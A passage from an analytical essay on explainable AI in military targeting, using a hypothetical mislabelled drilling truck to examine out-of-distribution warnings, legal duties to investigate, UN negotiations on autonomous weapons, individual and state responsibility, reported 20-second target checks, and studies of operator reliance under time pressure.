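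Kovite supports her doubts about people better than her hopes for explainable AI. She compares real soldiers with a technology that DARPA was still trying to develop, and says the technology's advantage depends on DARPA succeeding. She also quotes researchers from that effort who call it unethical to increase trust with a simplified description whose limitations users cannot understand. Wood could cite the same passage to support his own view.

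The disagreement has continued since. According to a 2025 article in the electronic-warfare magazine JED, users who cannot see which factors drove a recommendation find it virtually impossible to trust AI-generated strategies when lives are at stake. Wood replies in effect that a system can earn trust without giving reasons if it passes tests under many conditions. He also suspects that explanations users judge to be wrong would damage trust more than having none. But trust is only half of the problem, because the safety of the people near the drilling truck depends on whether the operator distrusts the system when it is wrong.

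By 2026 Wood accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, but he warns that they could also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's intuition. He thinks only research on real teams, with and without explanations, can settle the question.

### When conditions change

Training guides a handler well only while conditions resemble those in training. Wood acknowledges that new environments will always be difficult for AI systems, and that people who really know a system know they cannot be sure how it will behave there. But this knowledge protects people only if the handler notices that the environment is new.

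A soldier who sees a sandstorm will expect a rifle to jam, but a person may be unable to see a change that affects a recognition model, such as a different way of compressing the video. The change may also be a single unfamiliar object in a familiar landscape, like a drilling truck that the operator also mistakes for a launcher. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin found that people relied on a model more when the data differed from its training data, although the model performed worse on the unfamiliar data. Wood could answer that these people had not trained with the model as handlers would, but the result shows that people do not reliably notice the change by themselves.

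A warning that the input is unfamiliar would address this need more directly than an explanation, because handlers could see at a glance whether their experience still applies. Some evidence suggests that people act on such information. In an online study of health applications, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) gave participants a score that reflected how far the data had shifted from the training data. Participants trusted predictions with low scores less. *Engaging with AI* (2025) similarly found that showing a system's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while detailed explanations changed their reliance little.

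The main difficulty is producing a warning that works. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines two common methods. The simpler one treats a low value for the model's highest score as a sign of unfamiliar input. The drilling truck scored 0.91, so this method would give no warning. It would also raise false alarms over familiar but ambiguous objects, such as a launcher half hidden under a net.

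The other method uses the list of numbers, or features, that the network computes from an image just before it assigns the scores. If *e* is this list and *μ* is the average list for one category in the training data, the detector calculates (*e* − *μ*)Σ⁻¹(*e* − *μ*)ᵀ for each category and keeps the smallest result. The matrix Σ describes how the features vary in the training data, so a difference counts for less where the training images differ a lot. If the smallest result is large, the image is far from every known category.

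This fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish the new object. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. Given one familiar image and one dog, the detector would pick the dog as the unfamiliar one about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A network that has only learned to distinguish launchers from cars and tanks could have the same trouble with a drilling rig.

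Li and colleagues could improve detection by more than ten percentage points on average by using only the most relevant features. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar objects to identify those features, and the best features for one set of objects made detection worse for others. The health study reports high accuracy in telling whole datasets apart. These results suggest that a new sensor is more likely to trigger a warning than a single unfamiliar vehicle that closely resembles a target.

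A correct warning about unfamiliar input can still fail if the system also shows the operator its label. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items where a model had low confidence, and the model got 76 of them wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. When a targeting system detects unfamiliar input, it might therefore be better to withhold the label and have the operator identify the object unaided.

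Explanations could also help generate warnings. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, found that changes in a model's explanations can reveal a change in its behaviour better than existing methods based on its inputs or predictions. For example, a team might notice that the ground now has far more influence on the label "launcher" than it had last month. The method compares many cases, so it would probably be more useful to engineers monitoring a system than to an operator looking at one truck.

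Wood can fairly reply that warnings would not replace training, because operators would have to learn how often the warnings are false and what they miss. Otherwise, they would take the absence of a warning as an all-clear. Handlers who spend weeks trying to fool a model might also discover a fault that no detector would flag by driving a drilling rig past it, but only if someone thought to try that test.

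He could also restrict where the system operates. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, rejects the strong position that a human must always be present. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy trench for a short time. If everything in the trench is a lawful target, a wrong label does little harm to civilians. That restriction would not have helped at Arhab, where the drilling site was close to a village. There, the operator would need both the training and the warning, and neither is certain to reveal that a drilling truck has been mislabelled.

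## The view that explanations matter most for accountability after an attack

Some operators will approve the attack on the drilling truck whatever their training, and someone will then have to find out why. On another view of explainability, explanations matter most at this stage. States have a legal duty to investigate suspected violations of IHL, and a state may be unable to do so if nobody can work out why its system picked the wrong target.

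### The duty to investigate

*Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult*, published in the American online law journal Just Security in January 2023, derives the duty to investigate from two bodies of law. IHL obliges states to repress grave breaches, the most serious violations listed in the Geneva Conventions, and to suppress all other violations. International criminal law requires states that have accepted it by treaty to investigate and prosecute war crimes. A weapon that prevents an effective investigation makes it harder to trace a violation to a person.

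Neither body of law prescribes how to investigate. Each state decides how to run its inquiries and how much evidence is enough for a criminal charge. The ICRC recommends that states "use all feasible means" to collect and preserve evidence, but IHL does not list what they must collect.

This makes it hard to use the duty to investigate as an argument for banning opaque systems. A missile destroys itself on impact, along with much of the evidence of any fault in it, and it would be odd to conclude that a state breaches the duty by firing one. The duty is to make an effort to find out what happened, which may not produce an answer. It supports requiring militaries to save what they easily can, such as the image, the model version and the threshold, more strongly than it supports requiring that people be able to follow the model's reasoning.

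Just Security distinguishes between collecting evidence and assessing it. Investigators may collect operational logs, intelligence, footage, witness accounts, weapon fragments and local news reports. The opacity of AI could make collection harder, but digital systems could also make it easier by logging the moments before an attack. According to reports that Just Security cites, AI has helped to gather and analyse evidence in Ukraine, and algorithms have recorded and translated Russian military conversations. An investigator of the drilling-truck attack might have the image, the score of 0.91 and the time of the approval, but no log could record why a pilot mistook a drilling mast for a rocket launcher.

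Once investigators have the evidence, they must decide whether the harm came from malice, a technical glitch or a systemic problem, whose underlying causes could lead to more incidents. Just Security expects AI to make this harder. The same log could fit all three. A corrupted video frame might have produced the 0.91 score only once. The model might give a high score to every truck with a mast. Or the operator might have recognised the drill and used the label as cover. An explanation of the model's output could help distinguish a glitch from a systemic problem, but it could not rule out malice.

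Critics have accused states of too often calling an incident an accident when the cause was systemic. Without an explanation of the model's decision, it would be easier for a state to conclude that an incident was an accident and harder for outsiders to challenge that conclusion.

### A legal requirement to be explicable

Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapon reviews, goes further in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*. It proposes that the law on autonomous weapons include a requirement for "explicability", meaning that people can make sense of a technology's inner workings. The requirement would prohibit some systems outright. For the rest, it would give weapon reviewers something to test and help courts judge how people had used them.

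The rule would prohibit most neural networks if someone had to be able to account for every step from image to label, but very few systems if a list of inputs, training data and known weaknesses were enough. Such a list would still be useful to an investigator.

The group takes its model from civilian law and policy, where people harmed by automated data processing can be given an explanation as part of the response. Under a military equivalent, an armed force would owe an explanation to the survivors of an attack as well as to its own lawyers.

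### What governments have promised, and to whom

Governments have made narrower promises. NATO adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability" in its 2021 AI strategy. The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. The US defence department reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, the same year. JSP 936 (2024) contains the British defence ministry's rules for dependable AI. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a working draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems.

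| Text | Operative words | Who is meant to understand |
|---|---|---|
| NATO principle | AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Not specified |
| Political Declaration | Methods, data sources and documentation "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | The armed force's own staff |
| Directive 3000.09 | Interfaces "readily understandable to trained operators" | Operators |
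| JSP 936 | Systems and outputs "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Whoever counts as relevant |
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | "Understandable human-machine interfaces" and "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents | Operators, and the state's own investigators |

None of these passages mentions survivors, foreign prosecutors or the public. A military lawyer who investigates the drilling-truck attack would probably count as "relevant defense personnel", but a prosecutor at an international court would not. The words "appropriately" and "relevant" also let each state decide how much understanding is enough. An interface that clearly shows what the system is doing can be readily understandable in the American sense, even if it gives no reason for a label.

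Of the five, only the December draft deals directly with incidents in its quoted words, and its wording is stronger on incidents than on the operator's screen. States "should" provide understandable interfaces but "must" have mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. The mechanisms are internal, so each state would investigate itself.

That draft did not mention explainability or traceability. In January 2026, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recorded complaints from some participants that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for text on traceability and explainability to be restored, saying that people need both to understand a weapon's effects adequately.

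By July, a new draft had restored the words. Its paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate and function, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC linked the paragraph to the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Like Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC was concerned mainly with what people must understand before an attack.

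In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks on 3 September, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of IHL or as having a shared meaning. The chair kept the paragraph and added text to clarify the terms. Because an understanding is "difficult to ensure", the revised wording required only that people could understand. A state might meet that standard by providing an accurate manual, even if no operator had read it.

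The chair also shortened a paragraph near the end to give only the essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". This was probably the paragraph on investigations, which came last in the December draft.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations (2026). Earlier that day, in a session the United Nations also transcribed, Türkiye stated its understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data sets. An investigator who suspects bad training data needs those things, and a state that buys its system from a foreign company may not have them.

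The parties to the underlying treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, then met in Geneva until early on 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC said they had missed an opportunity. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block that approach.

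Even a binding version might not cover the drilling truck. The December draft applies only to autonomous weapons, and here an operator approved the attack. But the chair recorded on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do. A system that could also fire without approval might therefore fall under the rules even while a person approves each attack, though software that can only make recommendations would not.

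### Machine error and human error

Investigators who ask why the model made an error assume that they can separate its error from the errors of the people around it. Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that separating them is increasingly difficult. Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, was replying to Kevin Jon Heller, who argues in favour of autonomous weapons. Heller points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no crime. Armies already operate with this accountability gap, so he thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen it. He expects them to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, which would narrow the gap.

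Bo replies that the comparison requires separate counts of human and machine errors. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and people and machines contribute to the same mistakes. People label the training images and decide what counts as a target, and the system's proposals then influence the operator's decision.

She cites the lawyer Rebecca Crootof, who observes that equipment, data, user and communication errors compound each other. She also borrows the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's idea of a forced error, a real mistake by a person that earlier conditions in the system made inevitable. An operator who gets 20 seconds, a single camera view and hundreds of recommendations a day might make this kind of error.

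An inquiry that overlooks this can blame the wrong person. Bo describes research on aviation accidents in which control had shifted to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot. Some self-driving car cases have followed the same pattern. But a report that deals only with the model could clear everyone of blame. An explanation such as "The network relied on the mast" leaves out the officer who allowed only 20 seconds per target. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who studied mistaken strikes and found that "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". The person who prepares the target can blame pressure from the commander, and the commander can blame the intelligence. If a model were involved, both could blame that too.

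Bo considers the model's workings relevant. She expects future cases to depend on whether developers and users could foresee and understand the risk of unintended harm, and she warns that a black box may make it impossible to test causation. Foreseeability is easier to prove than causation. If a test report shows that the model labels 30 out of 100 drilling rigs as launchers, anyone who read it could foresee the error without knowing why it happens. But proving that a particular flaw caused a particular label may require a forensic explanation, which an investigator can't get from a black box.

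When Bo was writing, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system, so she was predicting what judges would do.

### Reed's doubts about forensic accountability

In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Esther Reed, an ethicist at the University of Exeter, doubts that the institutions meant to demand an account will do so. She uses "forensic accountability" to mean the obligation to inform an appropriate authority, such as a court, about one's conduct and justify it. She derives a related obligation on states from the rule on weapon reviews.

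She calls this kind of accountability unreliable because most states have no working procedure for weapon reviews. Without clear international rules, states and companies also interpret their obligations differently, and many states have a selfish interest in keeping the rules loose. She concludes that accountability for killing is "more of a human and political challenge than a technical one". Even a flawless explanation of the 0.91 would achieve little if no authority were willing to ask for it.

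Reed's remedy is imputed accountability, which means holding people or institutions to account for acts they may not have committed themselves. The ministry that fielded the system might answer for the attack on the truck although nobody could show which image or officer had caused it. That would suit compensation and political responsibility better than criminal punishment, because criminal courts generally punish people for their own fault. It would also give the ministry a reason to keep good records, if only to show that a supplier should share the cost. Reed acknowledges that such a mechanism would be hard to create, and the outcome in Geneva three years later gives little reason to be more hopeful.

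### What the law requires of people

Bo and Reed both lend support to the rival view that responsibility depends on what people did, regardless of why the model produced its output. Much of the existing law assigns responsibility this way.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Unless the Statute provides otherwise, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. An operator who sincerely mistook the truck for a launcher did not know that it was a civilian object. A mistake of fact is a defence under the Statute if it removes the required state of mind, and the wording does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A careless operator may therefore have committed no crime under the Statute.

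Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough to make an attack on civilians a war crime. Human Rights Watch says it is. So did the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. Bo says that this war crime requires direct intent, and cites a 2008 decision of the International Criminal Court in the Katanga case. She expects the law to move towards standards based on knowledge and risk, because people will increasingly supervise attacks and the usual failure will be not stepping in.

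Suppose an operator knows that one in ten of the model's launcher labels is wrong and approves the attack without checking an available second camera. The operator does not want to hit a civilian truck, so the operator commits no crime if the law requires direct intent. If recklessness is enough, a prosecutor could argue that the operator knowingly accepted a one-in-ten risk that a brief look at the second camera would have reduced. National military law may also punish lesser faults, such as neglect of duty.

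Under the Rome Statute, commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes committed by troops under their effective control. This applies if they knew or "should have known" that the troops were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or report them for investigation. Bo writes that many lawyers look to the commander to close the accountability gap. However, the rule normally requires a crime by a subordinate. An operator who made an honest mistake may not have committed a crime, and a recognition model is not a subordinate who can commit one. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the commander's own decision was criminal, such as an order to keep using a system that the commander knew could not tell trucks from launchers.

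A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. An injured party would need to show that the armed forces broke a rule, for instance by failing to take a feasible precaution, but would not need to identify an officer who meant harm. Lawyers dispute whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction. If it does not, the state may owe no compensation for a mistaken attack that killed only civilians.

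### What the operator could have known

Courts judge a commander's decision on the information available at the time. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged the need for the destruction by the situation as it had appeared to him. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it stated that commanders have to decide on the basis of information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time".

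If engineers discover six months after the attack that the model ignored everything but the mast, their explanation cannot establish what the operator knew at the time. A record of the screen can show the label, the score and any warning the operator had in view during those 20 seconds.

Even this record may not show whether the operator read or understood a warning on the screen, so investigators would still need testimony and training records. "Reasonably available" also covers more than what was on display, so a recording of the main screen alone would be incomplete. If one click would have opened a list of known confusions that included drilling rigs, the investigators should ask whether the operator knew about the list and had time to open it.

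A later explanation can matter more when judging people who had longer to decide. If the engineers' method already existed when the developers were testing the model, the developers could have used it to find the reliance on the mast, and investigators could ask why they did not look. If someone invented the method only after the attack, its result is little evidence of anyone's fault, though it may still help prevent future errors.

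Real-time explanations would also become evidence. An operator who approved the attack despite the line "no drilling rigs in training data" would find it harder to claim ignorance. If the screen had instead shown a plausible but false reason for the label, that would support the operator's claim to have made an honest mistake. Investigators would then turn to whoever had supplied the explanation and vouched for it.

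### Four findings about the drilling truck

Suppose the investigators discover that someone had labelled 40 pictures of drilling rigs as launchers in the training data. The labeller, whoever was supposed to check the labels, and the testers who failed to notice the result may all be at fault. The investigators still have to show that the labels made a difference. If the engineers correct them, retrain the model and get a score of 0.80 for the truck, the system would probably not have recommended it, because the threshold was 0.85. If the new score is 0.88, the bad labels contributed to the original score of 0.91, but the system would have recommended the truck anyway. Neither result shows that anyone knew about the bad labels. A tired contractor who clicked the wrong box two years earlier did not intend an attack on a drilling crew. A manager who received a report about the 40 pictures and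 shipped the model anyway bears much more responsibility.

The fault might instead lie in where the unit used the system, for example if the testers had tried it only in flat desert and the unit took it into the mountains. If the documentation limited the system to desert, the commander could no longer assume that using it was lawful, as Boothby would otherwise allow. If it set no limit, the investigators would turn to the testers and the legal reviewers who approved the system for general use. The investigators would need the version of the documentation that the commander had received, and evidence that the terrain mattered. If the model would have mistaken this truck for a launcher in the desert too, any breach of the limit by the commander did not cause the deaths.

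Causation is much easier to prove when someone has lowered the threshold. An officer had reduced it from 0.95 to 0.85 a week before the attack. The truck scored 0.91, so the system would not have recommended it under the old setting, and investigators can establish this without understanding the network. The officer who made the change and whoever authorised it must explain why. They may have had a good reason, such as launchers that the system had missed and that then fired on a town. Investigators would still need to prove what they expected the change to do. Suppose a test report showed that it would raise the number of recommendations from 100 to 150 a month and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 15. An officer who had read the report accepted 12 more errors a month in exchange for 38 more real launchers. A court might find that reasonable or reckless, depending on what else the officer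 did to catch the errors. If no such report existed, the officer's fault would be a different one, changing the setting without knowing how many errors it would add. The investigators would also need to know whether anyone told the operator that the recommendations had become less reliable.

An ignored warning most directly implicates the operator. The screen recording proves that the message "unfamiliar object" appeared next to the label for all 20 seconds, but the investigators must also find out whether the operator saw and understood it, and how often such warnings appeared. If 95 out of 100 were false alarms, operators may have learned to dismiss them, and the designers and the commander who tolerated this share the fault. The operator may also have had no realistic way to wait or ask for another view, which would make the approval a forced error in Kwik's sense. Because "unfamiliar"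 does not mean "civilian", a prosecutor who proved that the operator had read and understood the message could argue recklessness, but would still not have shown that the operator knew the vehicle was a drilling truck.

All four findings could be true of the same attack. With correct labels, the truck would have scored 0.80. Its actual score of 0.91 would have been too low under the old threshold. If the commander had kept the system in the desert, it would not have been near the truck, and if the operator had heeded the warning, he or she could have waited. Each of these people can truthfully tell the investigators that the drilling crew would have lived if someone else had done their job properly. A criminal court might convict none of them. The state would find it harder to blame others, because the officer, the commander and the operator were all acting on its behalf.

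## How much explanation an operator can use within seconds

The 20 seconds in the drilling-truck case is also the best-known public figure for how long a person spends on a target proposed by software. That figure comes from +972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender, published on 3 April 2024. In the extract published in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), one source describes spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

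### What the 20 seconds covered

The American news site Common Dreams quotes more of what this source, an intelligence officer known as B., told the magazine. B. was checking only that the target was a man, and said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. The whole approval took longer because permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage.

B. also mentioned doing dozens of these checks a day. Sixty targets would take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each and five hours at five minutes each, which would be hard but possible in a day. B. may have had other duties, but the number of targets does not by itself explain the haste. Pressure from above may explain more of it. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, sources told the Guardian that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed off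 on it, but that after 7 October 2023 they were constantly pressed for more targets. If the army chose to allow 20 seconds, it could have allowed more, and operators' lack of time for explanations would be partly a result of policy.

+972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers". In the original wording, one person describes their own habit, which is weaker evidence of a general practice.

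The Israeli military rejects the picture as a whole. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a fuller statement, the IDF (2024) said that an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither statement specifies how long any step takes or addresses the 20 seconds. B. could have spent 20 seconds on each target even if the rules are exactly as the IDF describes them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

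Other figures are less precise. In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress. According to Military Times, she cited Ukraine as an example of how AI cuts decision times from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. The Military Times report gives no measurements to support the comparison.

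The defence website War on the Rocks gives a more exact figure of about 86 seconds per targeting decision, based on the widely cited pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is for the whole military, not one person. If 50 teams had shared the work, each would have had 72 minutes per strike. Planners may also have picked many of the targets long before the war began.

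### Air defence, drone strikes and planned strikes

Firm public figures for different kinds of attack are hard to find, but simple arithmetic shows how widely the deadlines vary.

In air defence, the speed and detection range of the incoming weapon limit how long an operator has to decide. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it. War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences can complete an engagement without human intervention, within narrow limits that people set beforehand. Most of the useful explanation has to come while people are setting those limits. During the engagement, an operator who fears shooting down an airliner would do better to check the aircraft's speed and height than to read an account of the model's reasoning.

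A drone crew's deadline depends on the target's movements. If a truck is driving at 40 kilometres an hour towards a village two kilometres away, the crew has three minutes before it reaches civilians. If the truck is parked, the crew may have as long as the drone's fuel lasts. A drilling truck stays still while it drills, so the 20-second limit in the example would come from the unit's procedures rather than the truck's movements.

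Analysts may have days to study a building before a planned strike, which leaves time to read a long explanation. Time runs short because there are many targets on the list. Military Times, citing a Reuters investigation, mentions that the school in Minab had a website, which an analyst with a free hour could probably have found.

### Computing the explanation

Any deadline has to cover computing the explanation, reading it and acting on it. Computing time is the easiest to estimate. Suppose one run of the recognition model on one image takes 30 milliseconds.

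*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes two families of methods for making saliency maps. Perturbation methods, one of the two, alter the image and compare the model's output before and after. To explain the label "launcher", such a method might blank out a patch over the mast, run the model again, record how far the score falls and move on to the next patch. If it needs 1,000 altered copies and runs them one after another, it takes 30 seconds, which is longer than the 20 seconds the operator has.

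Gradient methods work backward through the network instead. The simplest one calculates ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the score *S* changes with the pixel value *x*ᵢ, and multiplies it by *x*ᵢ. A single backward pass gives this result for every pixel. Even if that pass takes twice as long as a normal run, the label and the map together take only 90 milliseconds.

Batching narrows the gap between the two families. The altered copies do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run many of them together. If a batch of 50 takes 150 milliseconds, 1,000 copies take 20 batches, or 3 seconds. Batching helps only if the processor has spare capacity. On a drone, a single image may already use all of a small processor's capacity. A batch of 50 would then take about 50 times as long as one image, so batching would save almost no time.

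Developers can also produce the map faster by using fewer altered copies of the image. Some perturbation methods blank out random parts of each copy and average the results, and their random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. Going from 1,000 copies to 100 cuts the computing time by a factor of ten but makes the random error about three times larger.

The system can also start computing an explanation before the operator begins reviewing the recommendation. If a recommendation waits two minutes in a queue, the system can finish even the 30-second map without delaying the operator. For a planned strike, computing time hardly matters.

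Explanation speed matters most when the picture keeps changing. At 25 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 40 milliseconds. A processor that needs 90 milliseconds to produce a label and a map can explain about 11 of the 25 frames each second. An operator could not study even 11 maps a second.

DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from a British-American defence research programme, presents a method for live feeds called selective relevance. It identifies the parts of the input that influenced the output, then selects those that change fastest between video frames or moments of audio. This separates the model's use of movement from its use of appearance. In a video of an explosion, the method marks the origin of the blast and parts of the debris cloud's leading edge as relevant for their movement, and other debris as relevant for its appearance. The operator gets a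 smaller and simpler picture than a full saliency map. The method can process video and sound together, and it runs on an edge processor, a small computer close to the sensor.

Selective relevance is more useful when an identification depends on movement. It might show that a model labelled a vehicle as a launcher because a mast was being raised, but it would have no movement to pick out if the truck were parked with its mast already up. DAIS rates the method at technology readiness level 3 or 4, roughly meaning that it works in the laboratory, and describes no trial with operators. DAIS also suggests that live explanations are convenient "at least while an operator is becoming familiar with a new asset". If so, they would help with the kind of training that Wood wants, as well as with decisions in combat.

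### Reading it and acting on it

A map that takes a tenth of a second to compute still takes several seconds to understand. Suppose the operator needs 8 of the 20 seconds to look at the video and 3 to choose an answer and confirm it. In the remaining 9 seconds, at four words a second, the operator can read 36 words, with no time to compare them with the video. If computing the explanation takes 3 of those 9 seconds, the limit falls to 24 words.

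An operator has time to read a well-chosen line, but not a ranked list of image features with their weights. For example, "Training data contained no drilling rigs" is six words long and takes a second and a half to read. Wood's objection that a brief explanation may omit whatever decided the output applies to any explanation short enough to read in the time available.

Checking a doubt can take much longer than forming one. Flying the drone round to see the truck from the other side might take a minute, and reaching someone who knows the area might take ten. An operator who has 20 seconds and can't extend them can only approve or refuse, so an explanation that raises a doubt is useful only if the unit accepts refusals. If the operator can take more time, the same six-word explanation can prompt a proper check.

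According to War on the Rocks, pausing to question a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. Losing that time seems to matter little when the target is a parked truck, but it could be fatal when a missile is 50 seconds away.

### Experiments on deadlines and on explanations

Research on explanations has paid little attention to deadlines. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, collected the challenges raised in 58 papers. They list only two papers under time constraints, neither peer-reviewed, compared with 23 that called for more formal definitions and measures. Recent experiments have tested time pressure and explanations separately, so the effect of giving an operator an explanation and only a few seconds to use it has to be inferred from the two kinds of study.

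The clearest recent result on time pressure comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which 28 participants assessed pathology cases with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. Reliance, measured by how far people moved from their own assessment towards the AI's, averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.017). The work resembles targeting in that people have to judge specialised material quickly while influenced by a machine's answer. But a pathologist can move part of the way towards the AI's estimate, whereas a targeting operator has to approve or refuse. The increase is also modest, and relying more on the advice does no harm when the advice is right.

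*Offloading Score* (2026) treats the effect of time pressure as well established and cites seven earlier studies for it. Its own experiment gave 40 people either one hour or four hours to complete a coding task. One hour is a tight limit for building a web application, but results like these may not apply to a decision made in 20 seconds.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) provides the most worrying evidence about explanations. It compared people who saw only a model's prediction with people who also saw an explanation written by a language model. People who saw explanations relied on the predictions more, but much of the increase came when the predictions were wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. Those who saw the most forcefully persuasive explanations also took much longer to answer. The study tested written explanations rather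 than saliency maps, and its online decisions were very different from an air strike, with no enemy and no casualties. Still, the finding is a direct warning about the tempting design of putting a fluent paragraph beside a target's label to explain why it was identified as a launcher.

Medical emergencies come closer to the pace of targeting. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested different kinds of AI support for clinicians in time-critical events. Over 816 observations, the kind of support affected diagnostic accuracy (*p* = 0.01) but had no detectable effect on the time to a first or final decision. The AI gave clinicians information and recommendations about the patient, not accounts of a model's reasoning, so the study is stronger evidence for giving operators better information about the target than for explaining the network.

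More time can have drawbacks too. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were better at resisting wrong advice from an AI system, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Participants chose how long to take, so some of this may be because they spent longer on harder cases, and the pattern shifted when the experimenters raised the stakes. Participants with more at stake also tended to defer to the AI more when it was wrong. If that holds for targeting, knowing that lives depend on the answer won't necessarily make an operator more sceptical.

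Deadlines and explanations each increased reliance in these experiments, so a 20-second deadline and a persuasive explanation together may make an operator rely on the label more than either would alone. The two effects may not add up, though, because a person in a hurry might skip the explanation, in which case it would have no effect.

A better test would be fairly easy to design. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals information in stages, which separates the effect of a prediction from the added effect of its explanation. It found that the benefit of AI support depends on the task. A military version could show trained analysts recorded drone video, then the AI's label, then its explanation, and repeat the trial with a 20-second limit, a two-minute limit and no limit.

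It would also have to measure what operators do with explanations. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticise researchers for asking people whether an explanation satisfied them when they could observe how people use it. They recommend also recording the time taken, but warn that this measure is noisy and does not necessarily reflect how well an explanation works. The pathology experiment gives a reason to distrust self-reports, because participants who felt more confident while working with the AI also relied on it more. An operator who reports that explanations make the job easier may just be approving more recommendations.

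### What counts as help

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in education, defines two ways a person can reach a wrong decision when an AI system advises them. They can follow a wrong suggestion (over-reliance) or ignore a correct one (under-reliance). An explanation can reduce one mistake while increasing the other, so an evaluation has to count them separately.

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 vehicles as launchers, of which 900 are launchers and 100 are not. The table shows what operators might do with no explanation and with each of three kinds of explanation. All the numbers are invented.

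| What the operator does or sees | Wrong recommendations caught, of 100 | Correct recommendations rejected, of 900 | Wrong targets approved | Right decisions, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| Checks without an explanation | 30 | 45 | 70 | 885 |
| Sees an informative explanation | 50 | 63 | 50 | 887 |
| Sees an alarming explanation | 50 | 225 | 50 | 725 |
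| Sees a persuasive explanation | 20 | 18 | 80 | 902 |

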